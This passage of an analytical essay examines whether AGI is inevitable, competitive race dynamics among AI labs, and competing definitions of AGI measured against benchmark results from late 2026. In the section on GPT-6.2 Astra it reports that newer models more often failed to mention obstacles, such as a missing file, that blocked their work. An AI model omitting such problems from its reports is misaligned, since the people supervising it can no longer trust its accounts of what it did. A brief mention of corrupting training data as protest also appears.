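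The strength of the loop depends on how much rivals react to each other. Suppose that each extra dollar one company spends leads its rivals to spend 50 cents, which leads to another 25 cents, and so on. The total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 dollars. If the reaction is 90 cents instead of 50, the total is 10 dollars. But if rivals react to cuts in the same way, a one-dollar cut by one company will reduce total spending by 10 dollars. A strong loop would make AGI's arrival depend heavily on what people expect, which is not what most people mean by "inevitable".

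### The evidence for the loop

Each link in the loop has a rival explanation, so it isn't enough to show that predictions and spending rose together.

| Link | What would show it | What else could explain the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions attract money | Investors or officials who paid because of the prediction | Growing sales and better models |
| Spending makes rivals speed up | Plans that changed in response to a particular rival | Cheaper chips or new methods that reach everyone at once |
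| Spending makes the prediction more credible | Forecasts that move when investment rises, before models improve | Forecasters reacting to better models |

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or perhaps even when people learned to control fire.

It is much harder to show that such statements bring in money. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) points to the funding round of up to $40 billion that OpenAI raised in 2025 to pursue AGI. But investors might have backed OpenAI for ChatGPT alone, which was one of the most popular products in the world. Better evidence would come from comparing similar companies that did and did not promise AGI, or from records of investors' discussions before they decided.

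There is some evidence of what government officials believe privately. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an account of background conversations with senior Biden administration officials, according to which they calculated "every move, every risk" to keep China from getting ahead in AI. If the account is accurate, winning votes was not their only reason for talking about a race.

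They may still have misjudged their rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing towards superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His claim probably goes too far, since DeepSeek and Alibaba say they are aiming for AGI, but it fits the Chinese government's emphasis on applications. The story is also useful to the people who tell it. According to *Against racing to AGI*, OpenAI has argued that restricting its use of copyrighted material would harm America's chances against China.

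A mistaken belief about a rival can still affect what gets built. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) describes the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium. The warning led eventually to the Manhattan Project, but Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb. The project continued even after Germany, its original reason for existing, surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb in July.

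The best evidence that AI companies react to each other comes from their founders. In a 2016 email reported by Tom's Hardware, Musk said that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its co-founder Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Musk also told OpenAI that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", according to Fortune (2024). As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from him and a little over $90 million from other donors. Musk later started a rival company, xAI. Hagy (2023) describes Musk and Altman as racing each other because they both fear that AI could wipe out humanity. Lawfare reports that Amodei left OpenAI because he feared that it did not take the dangers seriously enough, and then co-founded Anthropic.

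Fear of one developer thus helped create a second, and distrust of the second helped create at least one more. These emails became public through a legal dispute between Musk and OpenAI, so each side had reasons to be selective. They are good evidence of why a few founders entered the race, but they don't show how much sooner AGI will arrive as a result.

Forecasts of AGI may also influence the investment that forecasters use as evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), treats investment as a useful sign of when AGI will come, because investors are risking their own money. Some forecasting models also project AGI's date from trends in computing power and spending on hardware. But if investors have themselves relied on forecasts, a forecaster who cites their spending is counting the same belief twice.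 Sarma and colleagues recognise this problem, and recall that Gordon Moore called his law about the steady improvement of computer chips more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

In a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. This could reflect a feedback loop in which belief in AGI leads people to build toward it, and their progress strengthens the belief. However, ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the researchers may simply have been impressed by it.

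### Studies of how people talk about AGI

Several scholars have studied the language of inevitability directly, some using very few texts. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares two essays from the autumn of 2024: Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, about 1,000 words long, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times longer. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a writer's choice of words supports the writer's position in society.

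Barkett finds the same four moves in both essays. Each author distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Each presents AGI as the next stage of human progress, mentions risks that don't change his conclusion, and describes a future that seems to depend on companies like his own. Altman, for example, lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age before describing "the path to the Intelligence Age". He also sums up decades of decisions about what to research and fund as "deep learning worked".

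The example from Amodei is weaker. In the passage Barkett relies on, Amodei says humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI could get it there faster. That is a prediction about politics, and someone could accept it while doubting AGI will ever arrive. Amodei's remark about the transistor fits Barkett's argument much better, but he made it more than a year later.

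Barkett argues that because two competitors with such different styles wrote such similar essays, their position in the industry must be part of the explanation. It may well be, but Barkett acknowledges that imitation and shared market pressures could also have contributed, and the study has no third company for comparison. It also doesn't examine whether anyone believed the essays, so it can't show that they influenced investment.

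Fisher and Severini cover many more writers, chosen to illustrate a history of ideas rather than as a representative sample. They divide these writers into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. The two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or stagnate.

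The last disagreement is hard to settle from past trends because exponential growth looks much like the early part of an S-curve, which eventually levels off. The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees exponential growth where the forecaster Theodore Modis sees S-curves, and people have made wrong forecasts with both. The historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005, Modis expected internet use to level off at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it has reached about 92 per cent.

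Fisher and Severini also show how belief can look like independent evidence. In 2014 Nick Bostrom based his expectations about human-level AI on surveys of experts. In the most recent survey, only 31 per cent of those invited replied, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators ran. People who attend such conferences and answer such questions are probably more likely than other researchers to take AGI seriously.

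They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely "because enough powerful competitors within the AI space have come to believe" it. This is the clearest statement of the loop, but they base it on their reading and do not test it. They also say that anyone who expects AGI must argue for continued exponential progress. That is an exaggeration, because human ability is a fixed target that steady progress could also reach.

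Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the predictions keep attracting money because they are "deep hype", promises so vast and distant that people can hardly check them. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints. Nine kinds of uncertainty sustain deep hype. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would do, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. On this account, warnings of extinction help AI companies as much as promises of abundance do, because both make AGI seem momentous and its developers important.

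The evidence for this theory is thin. Belsunces Gonçalves relies on "a series of statements and documents" from AGI leaders without saying how many or how they were chosen. The paper also places a March 2023 open letter after a Senate hearing held that May, an awkward mistake in an account of how public statements set off events. Some of the predictions it mentions have dates that people can check. Shane Legg gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, and Amodei said powerful AI could come as early as 2026.

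The larger problem is that Belsunces Gonçalves assumes AGI is not technically feasible. If that is correct, the loop can waste a great deal of money but cannot produce AGI. Fisher and Severini's warning makes sense only if AGI is feasible, so the two critiques support each other less than they seem to.

### The charge that AGI is a myth

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender call AGI a vague name for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and say it helps executives avoid accountability while they collect billions in private and public money. They note that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, admitted he had no one-sentence definition of AGI.

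Their concern is with what people use the idea to excuse. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested that the emissions from AI systems were nothing to worry about because AGI would solve climate change. Hanna and Bender also think that promises of AGI helped to motivate Stargate, a huge American data-centre project, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025. (The Senate later removed the ban.)

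A claim can serve the person who makes it and still be true. Drug companies profit from saying that their drugs work, and many of the drugs do work. The speaker's interest affects only how strong the statement is as evidence. Suppose that 95 per cent of AI executives would predict AGI if it were near, and 90 per cent would predict it even if it weren't. One executive's prediction should then move someone who thought the chances were even from 50 to only about 51 per cent. The prediction is very weak evidence that AGI is near, but it isn't evidence that AGI is far away.

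Critics can have interests too. Hanna and Bender have a book to sell, *The AI Con*, but that doesn't make them wrong either. A vague definition also doesn't make something a myth. People reach middle age even though it has no exact definition. Hanna and Bender make a stronger case when they object to politicians and executives who treat AGI's benefits as certain and put off dealing with present problems, an objection that would hold even if AGI were close.

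### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

Altman argued in his email that AI's inevitability was a reason to help build it, and Anthropic has argued the same. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, the company says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the field to developers who care less about safety.

One argument for building AGI is that abstaining would make no difference, because someone else would do the same work. This is true only if the company's absence would not change when AGI arrives, how safe it is or what other developers do. A leading company can hardly meet all these conditions. Altman told Musk that they could probably recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field, and the absence of such a project would surely have changed something. Amodei says others would build AI "nearly as fast",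 which implies some delay. The founding of OpenAI also influenced at least Musk and Amodei, who both later started competitors.

The other argument is that abstaining would make things worse. Anyone who argues this accepts that the company's participation affects the outcome, and so has to count the harmful effects too. Suppose that a careless developer working alone has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A careful company, whose own AGI would have a 10 per cent chance, joins in and is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk falls to 15 per cent. But if competition makes both of them hurry and adds five percentage points to each one's risk, AGI probably arrives sooner and the overall risk returns to 20 per cent, so the company has not improved safety even though it is more careful than its rival.

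Amodei described in January how a lead could improve safety. Democracies would deny authoritarian countries advanced chips, gain a few years, and spend some of that time building AI more carefully. But he said American policymakers had largely rejected even these measures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticises him for essentially committing to the race and ruling out any serious attempt at an alternative.

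The excuse also becomes weaker when everyone uses it. Each of five companies might truthfully say that its withdrawal would delay AGI by only a month. But if all five withdrew, the delay could be many years, because nobody would be left at the frontier. Each company's excuse relies on the other four continuing, so it gives no company a reason to refuse to stop if the others do. A company that sincerely believes the excuse should therefore press for an agreement, as Anthropic began to do in June 2026.

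Some philosophers would reject the excuse that someone else will do the work anyway, even if it were true. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Someone who judges actions only by their results will disagree, but will still need to predict correctly what would happen if George refused.

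### Predictions that provoke resistance

Predicting AGI can also make it less likely. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect a technological one. If enough people believe that AGI is coming and will harm them, they may organise to stop it. Early signs include hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage models by corrupting their training data, and the 2023 strike in which American screenwriters demanded limits on the use of AI. Jedlička accepts that such protests are still far too small to halt AI, and that a society that suppressed them might become more committed to it.

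*Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (Eisikovits, 2024) describes people changing their minds about a technology that seemed permanent. For about 15 years, Americans treated smartphones and social media as a fact of life. Then evidence emerged that they were harming teenagers' mental health, and school districts across the country began to ban phones. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to limit how people use AI. It is less relevant to whether companies will build AGI, because a school can ban phones without other schools agreeing, and manufacturers kept making phones.

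## Definitions of AGI, and how the systems of late 2026 measure against them

Some people think it is too late to argue about stopping AGI because it is already here. Nobody can check that claim without a definition of AGI. Senior figures at OpenAI and Nvidia said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but neither defined it, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Researchers have proposed many definitions, which differ mainly in which people they compare the AI with, which tasks they count and how well the AI has to do.

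### OpenAI's charter and DeepMind's levels

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The definition covers the work people are paid to do and compares systems with the people who do it now. It also requires autonomy, so a system that needs someone to set up and check every step would not qualify, however good its output.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd takes the charter to mean that an employer would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job. The charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts. If physical work counts, AGI would have to include robots that can lay bricks and look after patients.

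Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. They also object to making AGI depend on whether a system is used, and would rather ask what it could do. If a law kept AI out of medicine, an AI that was better than most doctors would produce no economic value there, but its abilities would be the same.

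Google DeepMind's scheme rates performance and generality separately. An "Emerging AGI" does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, across a wide range of tasks. A "Competent AGI" reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" and "Exceptional" AGI require the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a superintelligence outperforms everyone.

"Skilled" here means having the skill in question. To rate an AI's written English, for example, one would compare it only with the writing of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This sets a much higher standard than a comparison with people picked at random, most of whom cannot write a computer program at all.

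The scheme leaves out physical tasks but treats some abilities as prerequisites, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help. Morris and colleagues put the ChatGPT of 2023 at the Emerging level. They think most earlier definitions of AGI correspond to Competent AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Exceptional AGI, two levels higher.

### A score out of 100

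Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" are at least equal to those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they use Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built up over a century by analysing which test results tend to go together. They choose ten broad abilities, give each 10 points, and count a total of 100 as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

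| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

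Storing long-term memories is the only ability on which both models scored zero. A tester might ask the model to summarise the ending of a story it saw yesterday, or to lay out a balance sheet to a standard they discussed earlier in the week. Developers often work around this weakness by putting a lot of text into the model's context window, which holds the material it can take in at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality.

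In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting the ten abilities equally. An AI that scores 90 per cent on speed and zero on long-term memory still gets nine points towards AGI for its speed, although a system that cannot retain anything new hardly seems generally intelligent. This is a good objection to treating the total as a measure of how close a system is to AGI, but it doesn't affect the definition itself, because a system needs full marks on every ability to reach 100, whatever the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a system with 90 points and no lasting memory would be badly impaired, and recommend publishing all ten scores.

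One advantage of this definition is that psychologists settled the list of abilities in advance, so nobody can narrow it after seeing what a model is good at. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) acknowledges this advantage but finds it unclear whether the definition allows a model to rely on a person to prompt it. If so, a model could score 100 without the autonomy that OpenAI's charter requires.

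The comparison group is also harder to match than it sounds. Few university graduates would get full marks in all of calculus, music and reaction time, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 represents someone highly proficient in everything tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving the same tasks, instructions and tools to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, which would show how many people reach the standard.

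### Efficiency at learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from earlier ones. If one person plays chess well after 20 games and another needs 2,000 to reach the same level, the first is more intelligent in this sense. Chollet thinks that tests of skill measure the wrong thing, because a developer can raise a system's skill with enough training data. A high score on a familiar kind of task may therefore show very little intelligence.

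Chollet's definition gives a scale but no threshold for AGI. ARC Prize, an organisation he co-founded, sets one in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". No test could include more than a small sample of those skills.

### Typical people and exceptional ones

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, now distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. A minimal AGI can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do" (quoted in StationLM's *Google DeepMind*). Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies.

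Minimal AGI is easier to reach than Competent AGI because the AI only has to match typical people, who are worse at most tasks than people with the relevant skill. But it is also harder, because Legg's definition seems to allow no gaps in ordinary abilities, while Competent AGI requires good performance only on most tasks. An AI that could do almost everything except follow a conversation between four people might be a Competent AGI, but not a minimal one.

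Legg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that generality is hard to measure because tests are much easier to build around something specific. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes the two-part test he proposes. The AI first has to pass a large set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to every detail of the system then spend months looking for something it cannot do. The AI qualifies if they find no weak point.

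Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a standard close to Legg's full AGI. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915.

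A system that passed this test would have achieved something astonishing, but it might still be unable to plan a holiday or understand a joke. Nearly everyone alive would fail, so failing would not show that a system was less intelligent than most people. The test would also be hard to run, because the text that survives from before 1912 is a small fraction of the text used to train current models, and a single later physics book in the training data could spoil the result.

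### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, avoided general definitions and listed ten tasks. In December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes.
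2. Understand a new novel equally well.
3. Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
7. Write Pulitzer-quality books.
8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays.
9. Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries.
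10. Turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

They agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to each task with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges decides. The bet leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that its outcome does not depend on progress in robotics.

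They say that ordinary adults can do four of the tasks, two need an expert, and four would be hard even for the most capable people alive. An AI that could do only the first six would therefore fail. To pass, it would also have to do at least two that hardly any human could. But an AI could pass without being able to follow a film, which Legg's minimal AGI would have to do.

### What GPT-6 Astra scored

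OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI-3 tests in the table below, and the other figures are OpenAI's, as the AGI Society lists them.

| Test | What it asks | What it leaves out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | Deciding which problems are worth solving | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, reasoning kept | Work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games | Open-ended goals and unpredictable events | 99.9% |
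| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | The same | The same | 62.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | Work away from the computer | 72.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions in many academic fields | Questions nobody has answered yet | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automate office work | Getting better at a job over months | 41.4% |

ARC-AGI-3 is the closest of these to Chollet's idea of intelligence. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out what each action does, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent for two leading models from earlier in 2026.

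Astra's two scores come from different software connecting the model to the games. In the standard set-up, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, OpenAI's software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With its reasoning kept, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent, even on the lowest reasoning setting. In the standard set-up, it scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on the reasoning setting. So most of its failures there seem to come from losing track of what it had worked out, rather than being unable to work it out.

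OpenAI had already found something similar with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level in the official set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six of the game's levels once it could keep its reasoning.

It is debatable which set-up is fairer. People don't forget their reasoning between moves, so keeping Astra's reasoning makes the test more like what human players experience. But the standard set-up treats every company's models alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way too.

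Astra also learned efficiently when it kept its reasoning and ran on its highest setting. It needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Excluding people who gave up makes the baseline somewhat harder to beat.

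This is impressive evidence that Astra can learn new games, but it counts only experience within the game. Chollet's definition also accounts for what a system learned beforehand, and Astra learned from far more text than anyone could read. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet. People also bring years of experience to a new game, and nobody knows how to measure that experience and Astra's training on the same scale. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, partly because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

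Astra's mathematics is far beyond what almost any human could do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. But some of OpenAI's most striking work came from a different system. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society rightly warns against crediting one model with what several models did.

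Percentages from different tests are not on the same scale, so the much lower office score does not by itself show that Astra is weaker at office work. A typical office worker might score above or below 41.4 per cent, depending on how hard the tasks are. Without a human score for comparison, the figure shows only that Astra fails at more than half of these tasks.

### How long a task AI can finish

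METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the longest horizon among public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

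Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, but a success rate of one half is low for an employee. Suppose that a model is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is then

0.5^(t/27).

For a 90 per cent chance of success, the task can last only about four hours, and for 99 per cent only about 23 minutes. Real errors are less regular than this calculation assumes, and a model can sometimes correct its own. The calculation still shows why a system with a horizon of several days can need someone to check its work.

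If the trend continued, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months. But METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and few jobs consist of a single year-long problem with an answer at the end. A head teacher spends the year dealing with staff, parents and emergencies, and it may take several years to see whether the decisions were good. METR does find that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation, and are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

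### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which had come out two months earlier. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would normally take about four months. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. The index is useful for comparing models with each other, but a record score doesn't show how a model compares with a person.

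In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2 also scored highest on FrontierCode 2.0, with 49.1 per cent. This test, from the coding company Cognition, grades software changes by whether the person in charge of the project would accept them. Older coding tests mostly checked whether a program worked. The person in charge also wants code that others can understand and that fits the rest of the project, so FrontierCode is closer to measuring what employers pay programmers for.

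OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models failed more often than their predecessors to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding product substantially reduce the problem. Models that don't report such obstacles are hard to leave unsupervised. The problem also matters for DeepMind's levels, because Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask for help among the prerequisites for AGI.

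### Lasting learning and physical work

None of these tests measures whether a model gets better at a job by doing it. A new employee is usually far more useful after six months than on the first day, because they have learned which customers complain, which figures to distrust and whom to ask about what. Ordinary use does not change what a language model learned in training. It can use what a user tells it during a conversation, but in later conversations it depends on notes or records that other software has saved.

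Keeping Astra's reasoning during a game is therefore different from lasting learning. Saved notes can help a model a lot, as they can help a person with amnesia, but the model has to find the right ones and read them again each time. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that such notes can replace real long-term memory on tasks that build up weeks of context. Todd, writing before Astra's release, thought models could not learn from more than about a week of experience. A direct test would be to give a model the same job for several months and measure whether it handled new cases better at the end than at the start.

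Most of the definitions deliberately leave out physical work. Morris and colleagues say that physical skill makes a system more general but shouldn't be required. Others disagree, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a "coffee test" in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. A language model without a body fails this test and is unlikely to replace a plumber, but that is a weak reason to deny that it is intelligent, since a paralysed person can be a brilliant physicist.

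### Uneven ability

The measurements show what researchers call "jagged" ability, in which a model is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. It is therefore often wrong to assume that a model that is brilliant at one task is at least adequate at easier ones. The assumption is natural because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can solve research problems in mathematics, for example, can almost certainly remember what a colleague said last week.

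The gaps also change quickly. Early in 2026 Todd listed several tasks at which the best models were worse than almost all humans, including anything that took more than a couple of days to manage and dealing with people trying to cheat them. He also noted that they couldn't finish a Pokémon game that children can complete. By July, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*. A list of things AI cannot do may therefore be out of date within months, so it is risky to deny that AGI has arrived on the basis of any single item.

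Definitions of AGI lead to different conclusions mainly because the systems' abilities are uneven. A system can meet a definition that requires good performance on most tasks despite some weaknesses, but a single weak ability can rule it out if the definition requires everything people can do. GPT-5's average across the ten abilities was 57 per cent, but its lowest score was zero.

### The definitions against the evidence

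| Definition | Compared with | Threshold | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Emerging AGI | Unskilled people | As good or somewhat better across a wide range of tasks | ChatGPT reached this level in 2023 | Met |
| DeepMind's Competent AGI | Skilled adults | The median on most cognitive tasks, with the ability to learn new skills | No standard test covers most cognitive tasks | Untested |
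| OpenAI's charter | People who do the work now | Better at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Astra fails most AutomationBench tasks, and the best public models fail half of 27-hour tasks | Not met |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Full marks on ten abilities | GPT-5 scored 57%, but the scores do not cover the models of late 2026 | Untested |
| ARC Prize | People in general | Learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | Astra beats the human baseline, but only in simple games | Untested |
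| Legg's minimal AGI | Typical people | No weak point after months of searching | Legg still placed it in the future in November 2026 | Not met |
| Hassabis | People, including the most gifted | The full range of human cognitive abilities | In October 2026 Hassabis expected it in two to three years | Not met |
| Marcus and Brundage | Ordinary adults, experts and the most gifted | Eight of ten tasks | The bet runs until the end of 2027 | Untested |

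The verdict on OpenAI's charter definition is less certain than some of the others because AutomationBench has no human score for comparison. But the charter requires systems that can do most paid work with little supervision, and a model that fails half of its three-day software tasks cannot yet replace most programmers, let alone most workers.

The verdicts under Legg's and Hassabis's definitions rely heavily on the two men's own judgement. On 25 November 2026 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at about 65 per cent, according to Digg, so he evidently didn't think it had already arrived. Both men could be wrong, but they know Google's models unusually well and have no obvious reason to understate what their company has achieved.

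The amount of evidence on the "untested" tasks varies widely. Several of the Marcus–Brundage tasks now look within reach. Astra's formal version of the Navier–Stokes proof is good evidence for the tenth task, although full success requires converting 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Its ARC-AGI-3 results are relevant to the fourth, but those games are much simpler than most commercial video games. A correct solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might satisfy judges on the ninth, but a different model produced the proposed solution. Astra's scores don't show whether it could write a book or screenplay that deserved a major prize.

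### The same scores under different definitions

A hypothetical AI shows how much the choice of definition can matter. It is tested on 100 cognitive tasks that together cover most of what people do. On 80 of them, including learning new skills, it scores at the 60th percentile of skilled adults. On the other 20, including keeping track of a family's plans over several months, it scores at the 10th percentile and does worse than a typical person.

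This AI is a Competent AGI, because it beats the median skilled adult on most tasks. It isn't a minimal AGI, because it can't keep track of a family's plans as well as typical people can.

Whether an AI that is better than the median skilled adult at 80 per cent of the tasks on a list satisfies OpenAI's charter depends on how jobs combine those tasks. If each job requires ten tasks, each drawn at random from the list, the AI can outperform people in only about 11 per cent of jobs (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If those jobs account for a similar share of economic value, the AI falls far short of "most economically valuable work".

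If developers then fixed 15 of the 20 weaknesses, the figure would rise to 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, and the AI would meet the charter's threshold. An increase of less than a fifth in its success rate on individual tasks would more than quintuple the share of jobs it could do. In real life, weaknesses cluster in certain jobs and people can reorganise work around them, so the change would probably be less abrupt. Still, steady progress on the weakest abilities could suddenly affect employment.

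### Vagueness near the threshold

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared approaching AGI with driving into the San Francisco Bay Area. When the driver is in Chicago, everyone agrees on roughly where the Bay Area is and that the driver isn't there yet. After Sacramento, the driver reaches Vacaville, which is in one of the region's nine official counties but more than 50 miles from San Francisco, and people disagree about whether the driver has arrived. Once the driver is in the middle of San Francisco, everyone agrees that the driver has arrived.

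Definitions of AGI behave in the same way. Suppose that seven definitions are in use and a system meets k of them. Of the 21 possible pairs of definitions, k(7 − k) give different answers. That is 12 pairs when the system meets three or four definitions, and zero when it meets none or all seven. Disagreement about whether a system is AGI should therefore grow as AI gets close to the human level, whereas in the 1990s all seven definitions would have given the same answer.

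Because AI models have uneven abilities, a model may pass one threshold for AGI years before another, for example when one depends on mathematics and the other on memory. During those years, reasonable people who accept the same test results may disagree about whether it is AGI. A model that improved at everything together would pass most of the thresholds within a short time, which would leave a shorter period for this disagreement.

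But a concept with unclear edges can still have clear cases. A pocket calculator meets none of these definitions, while a system that could learn and perform every human job better than the people now doing it would meet nearly all of them. Todd thinks the human level is worth marking, even roughly, because AI that can do only some of what people can do remains a tool that makes them more productive, while AI that can do almost all of it would be more like additional workers.

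Some purposes do require a precise definition of AGI. A court applying Sanders and Casar's bill would have to decide whether a product matched humans broadly enough to be illegal. Todd recommends naming specific abilities wherever possible, such as automating AI research or doing most remote jobs at the cost of a skilled human or less. These have borderline cases too, but people can at least debate each ability separately.

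## The case that AGI is already here, and the replies

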